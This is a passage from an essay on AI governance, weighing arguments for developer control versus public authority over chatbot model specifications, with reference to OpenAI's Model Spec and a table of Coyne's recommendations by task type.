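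Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests a much smaller constraint. Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and its latest Claude Opus model before changing the document, and would say publicly if it overrode either. The public would learn about some disagreements but have no say in them.

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observed in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (November 2026) that little independent guidance exists for writing model specifications, although developers around the world have begun to publish them.

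### The case for developer control

One advantage of leaving the specification to the developer is that it is clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a public panel decides that a chatbot may recommend specific drug doses, and a user dies after following its advice. The company could blame the panel, and the panel could reply that the company built the chatbot. Coyne suggests that keeping responsibility with developers may be desirable because it avoids such a gap in accountability.

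This worry seems manageable. A company that agrees to follow a panel's decisions still chooses to sell the product, and the law could hold it liable for the results. The company could also publish in advance which decisions it won't accept, though each exception would reduce the panel's authority.

Developers also have an interest in their own products. A chatbot's tone affects its maker's reputation, and Coyne thinks a company may have a free speech interest too. He considers these interests fairly strong reasons for developer control over style and helpfulness, and weaker reasons elsewhere. If a company wants its chatbot to sound cheerful, people who find this irritating can use another one. But that option doesn't help someone who never chose the chatbot, such as the sister who receives a furious message that it encouraged.

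In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. Broad participation takes a lot of resources, and he thinks it is largely redundant where democratic institutions can already govern the technology. He also doubts that it is the right response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions.

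His objection is strongest where a legislature can act. If a society wants to ban chatbots from giving children dangerous advice, a law would bind every company, while a panel at OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. But his alternative has a drawback for political speech, because many people would object if the government decided how chatbots should describe its tax plan. A randomly chosen panel might be more acceptable.

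### The case for public authority

The main argument against developers writing the specification is that a few people's decisions affect hundreds of millions of users. Coyne warns that developer control risks elitism and paternalism because it gives power to "an arbitrary few designers or developers". Users can change many of a chatbot's defaults, but not its root-level rules.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its 2025 study said that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. Its October 2025 Model Spec listed as a "red-line" principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped. Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles were unchanged a year later.

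OpenAI shares control mainly by letting users and developers override defaults, so the case for voting is strongest for the rules that nobody can override. But in the 2025 study, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt the public's proposals the higher they went in its hierarchy of instructions, which means the public has the least influence over the rules users can't opt out of.

One reasonable defense of this arrangement is that many of those rules concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and people comparing a few answers may not know enough to judge them. That is a good reason to give a panel more time and expert advice, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, but a weaker reason to leave the public out of questions that depend on values, such as how much privacy to give up for safety.

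A binding vote would also require deciding who can vote. Huang and colleagues warn that the views of American adults are unlikely to match those of other populations. OpenAI's sample was more international, but a third of it came from one country and everyone could read English. If a company gave each country votes in proportion to its population, people in small countries might have to use a chatbot whose rules about religion were set by voters in larger ones. Separate rules for each country would avoid this, but could leave a national minority worse off than a single international rule would.

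OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults that reflect different values. If users could choose among them, fewer questions would need a vote.

### Which questions should the public decide?

Coyne recommends different answers to this question for different tasks, with a separate rating process for each. The choice depends first on what makes a response right. If facts determine that, the company needs people who know them. If a community's beliefs determine it, the company needs evidence of those beliefs. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither facts nor community standards settle the matter, either the developer or the public could decide, and the arguments about ownership, responsibility and legitimacy become relevant.

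| Task | Example | Coyne's recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | There is no objective answer, and the product belongs to the company |
| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | Refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy |
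| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community views | The answer depends on community standards |
| Factual accuracy | Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about facts | The designers know no more about it than the annotators |

In the election example, who won is a fact that no panel can change by voting. A panel could have authority over whether the chatbot answers the question, but if the chatbot does answer, the company should make sure the answer is true.

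Coyne's recommendation is also closer to voting on the specification than it first appears. Whether a chatbot should answer questions about disputed elections is a general question, so a panel could settle it once and ordinary raters could apply the result. Letting the public decide individual cases is more useful when a new controversy arises or a rule turns out to be ambiguous, as with the "unfunded" tax plan. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law. A representative panel could decide a small number of these cases, and raters could treat its decisions as precedents.

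The recommendations don't settle how to weigh one value against another. For example, an answer might be accurate but offensive, and the company would still have to choose even with evidence on both points. Coyne recognizes this problem and suggests asking again whether the developer, evidence or the public should determine the trade-off. The developer could reasonably decide trade-offs about a chatbot's tone, but a political joke that many people find offensive looks more like a matter for the public.

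Coyne also warns against what he calls "responsibility laundering", a term he adapts from work on "agency laundering" by Rubel, Castro and Pham. A company might say it deferred to experts or to representatives of the public while keeping control of the result. The raters would then seem partly responsible for any harm, although most of the responsibility would still belong to the company.

OpenAI's 2025 study avoids the worst form of this, because the company disclosed that its staff reviewed the proposals and rejected some. But it would be misleading to cite the 80% agreement as a public mandate for the Model Spec.
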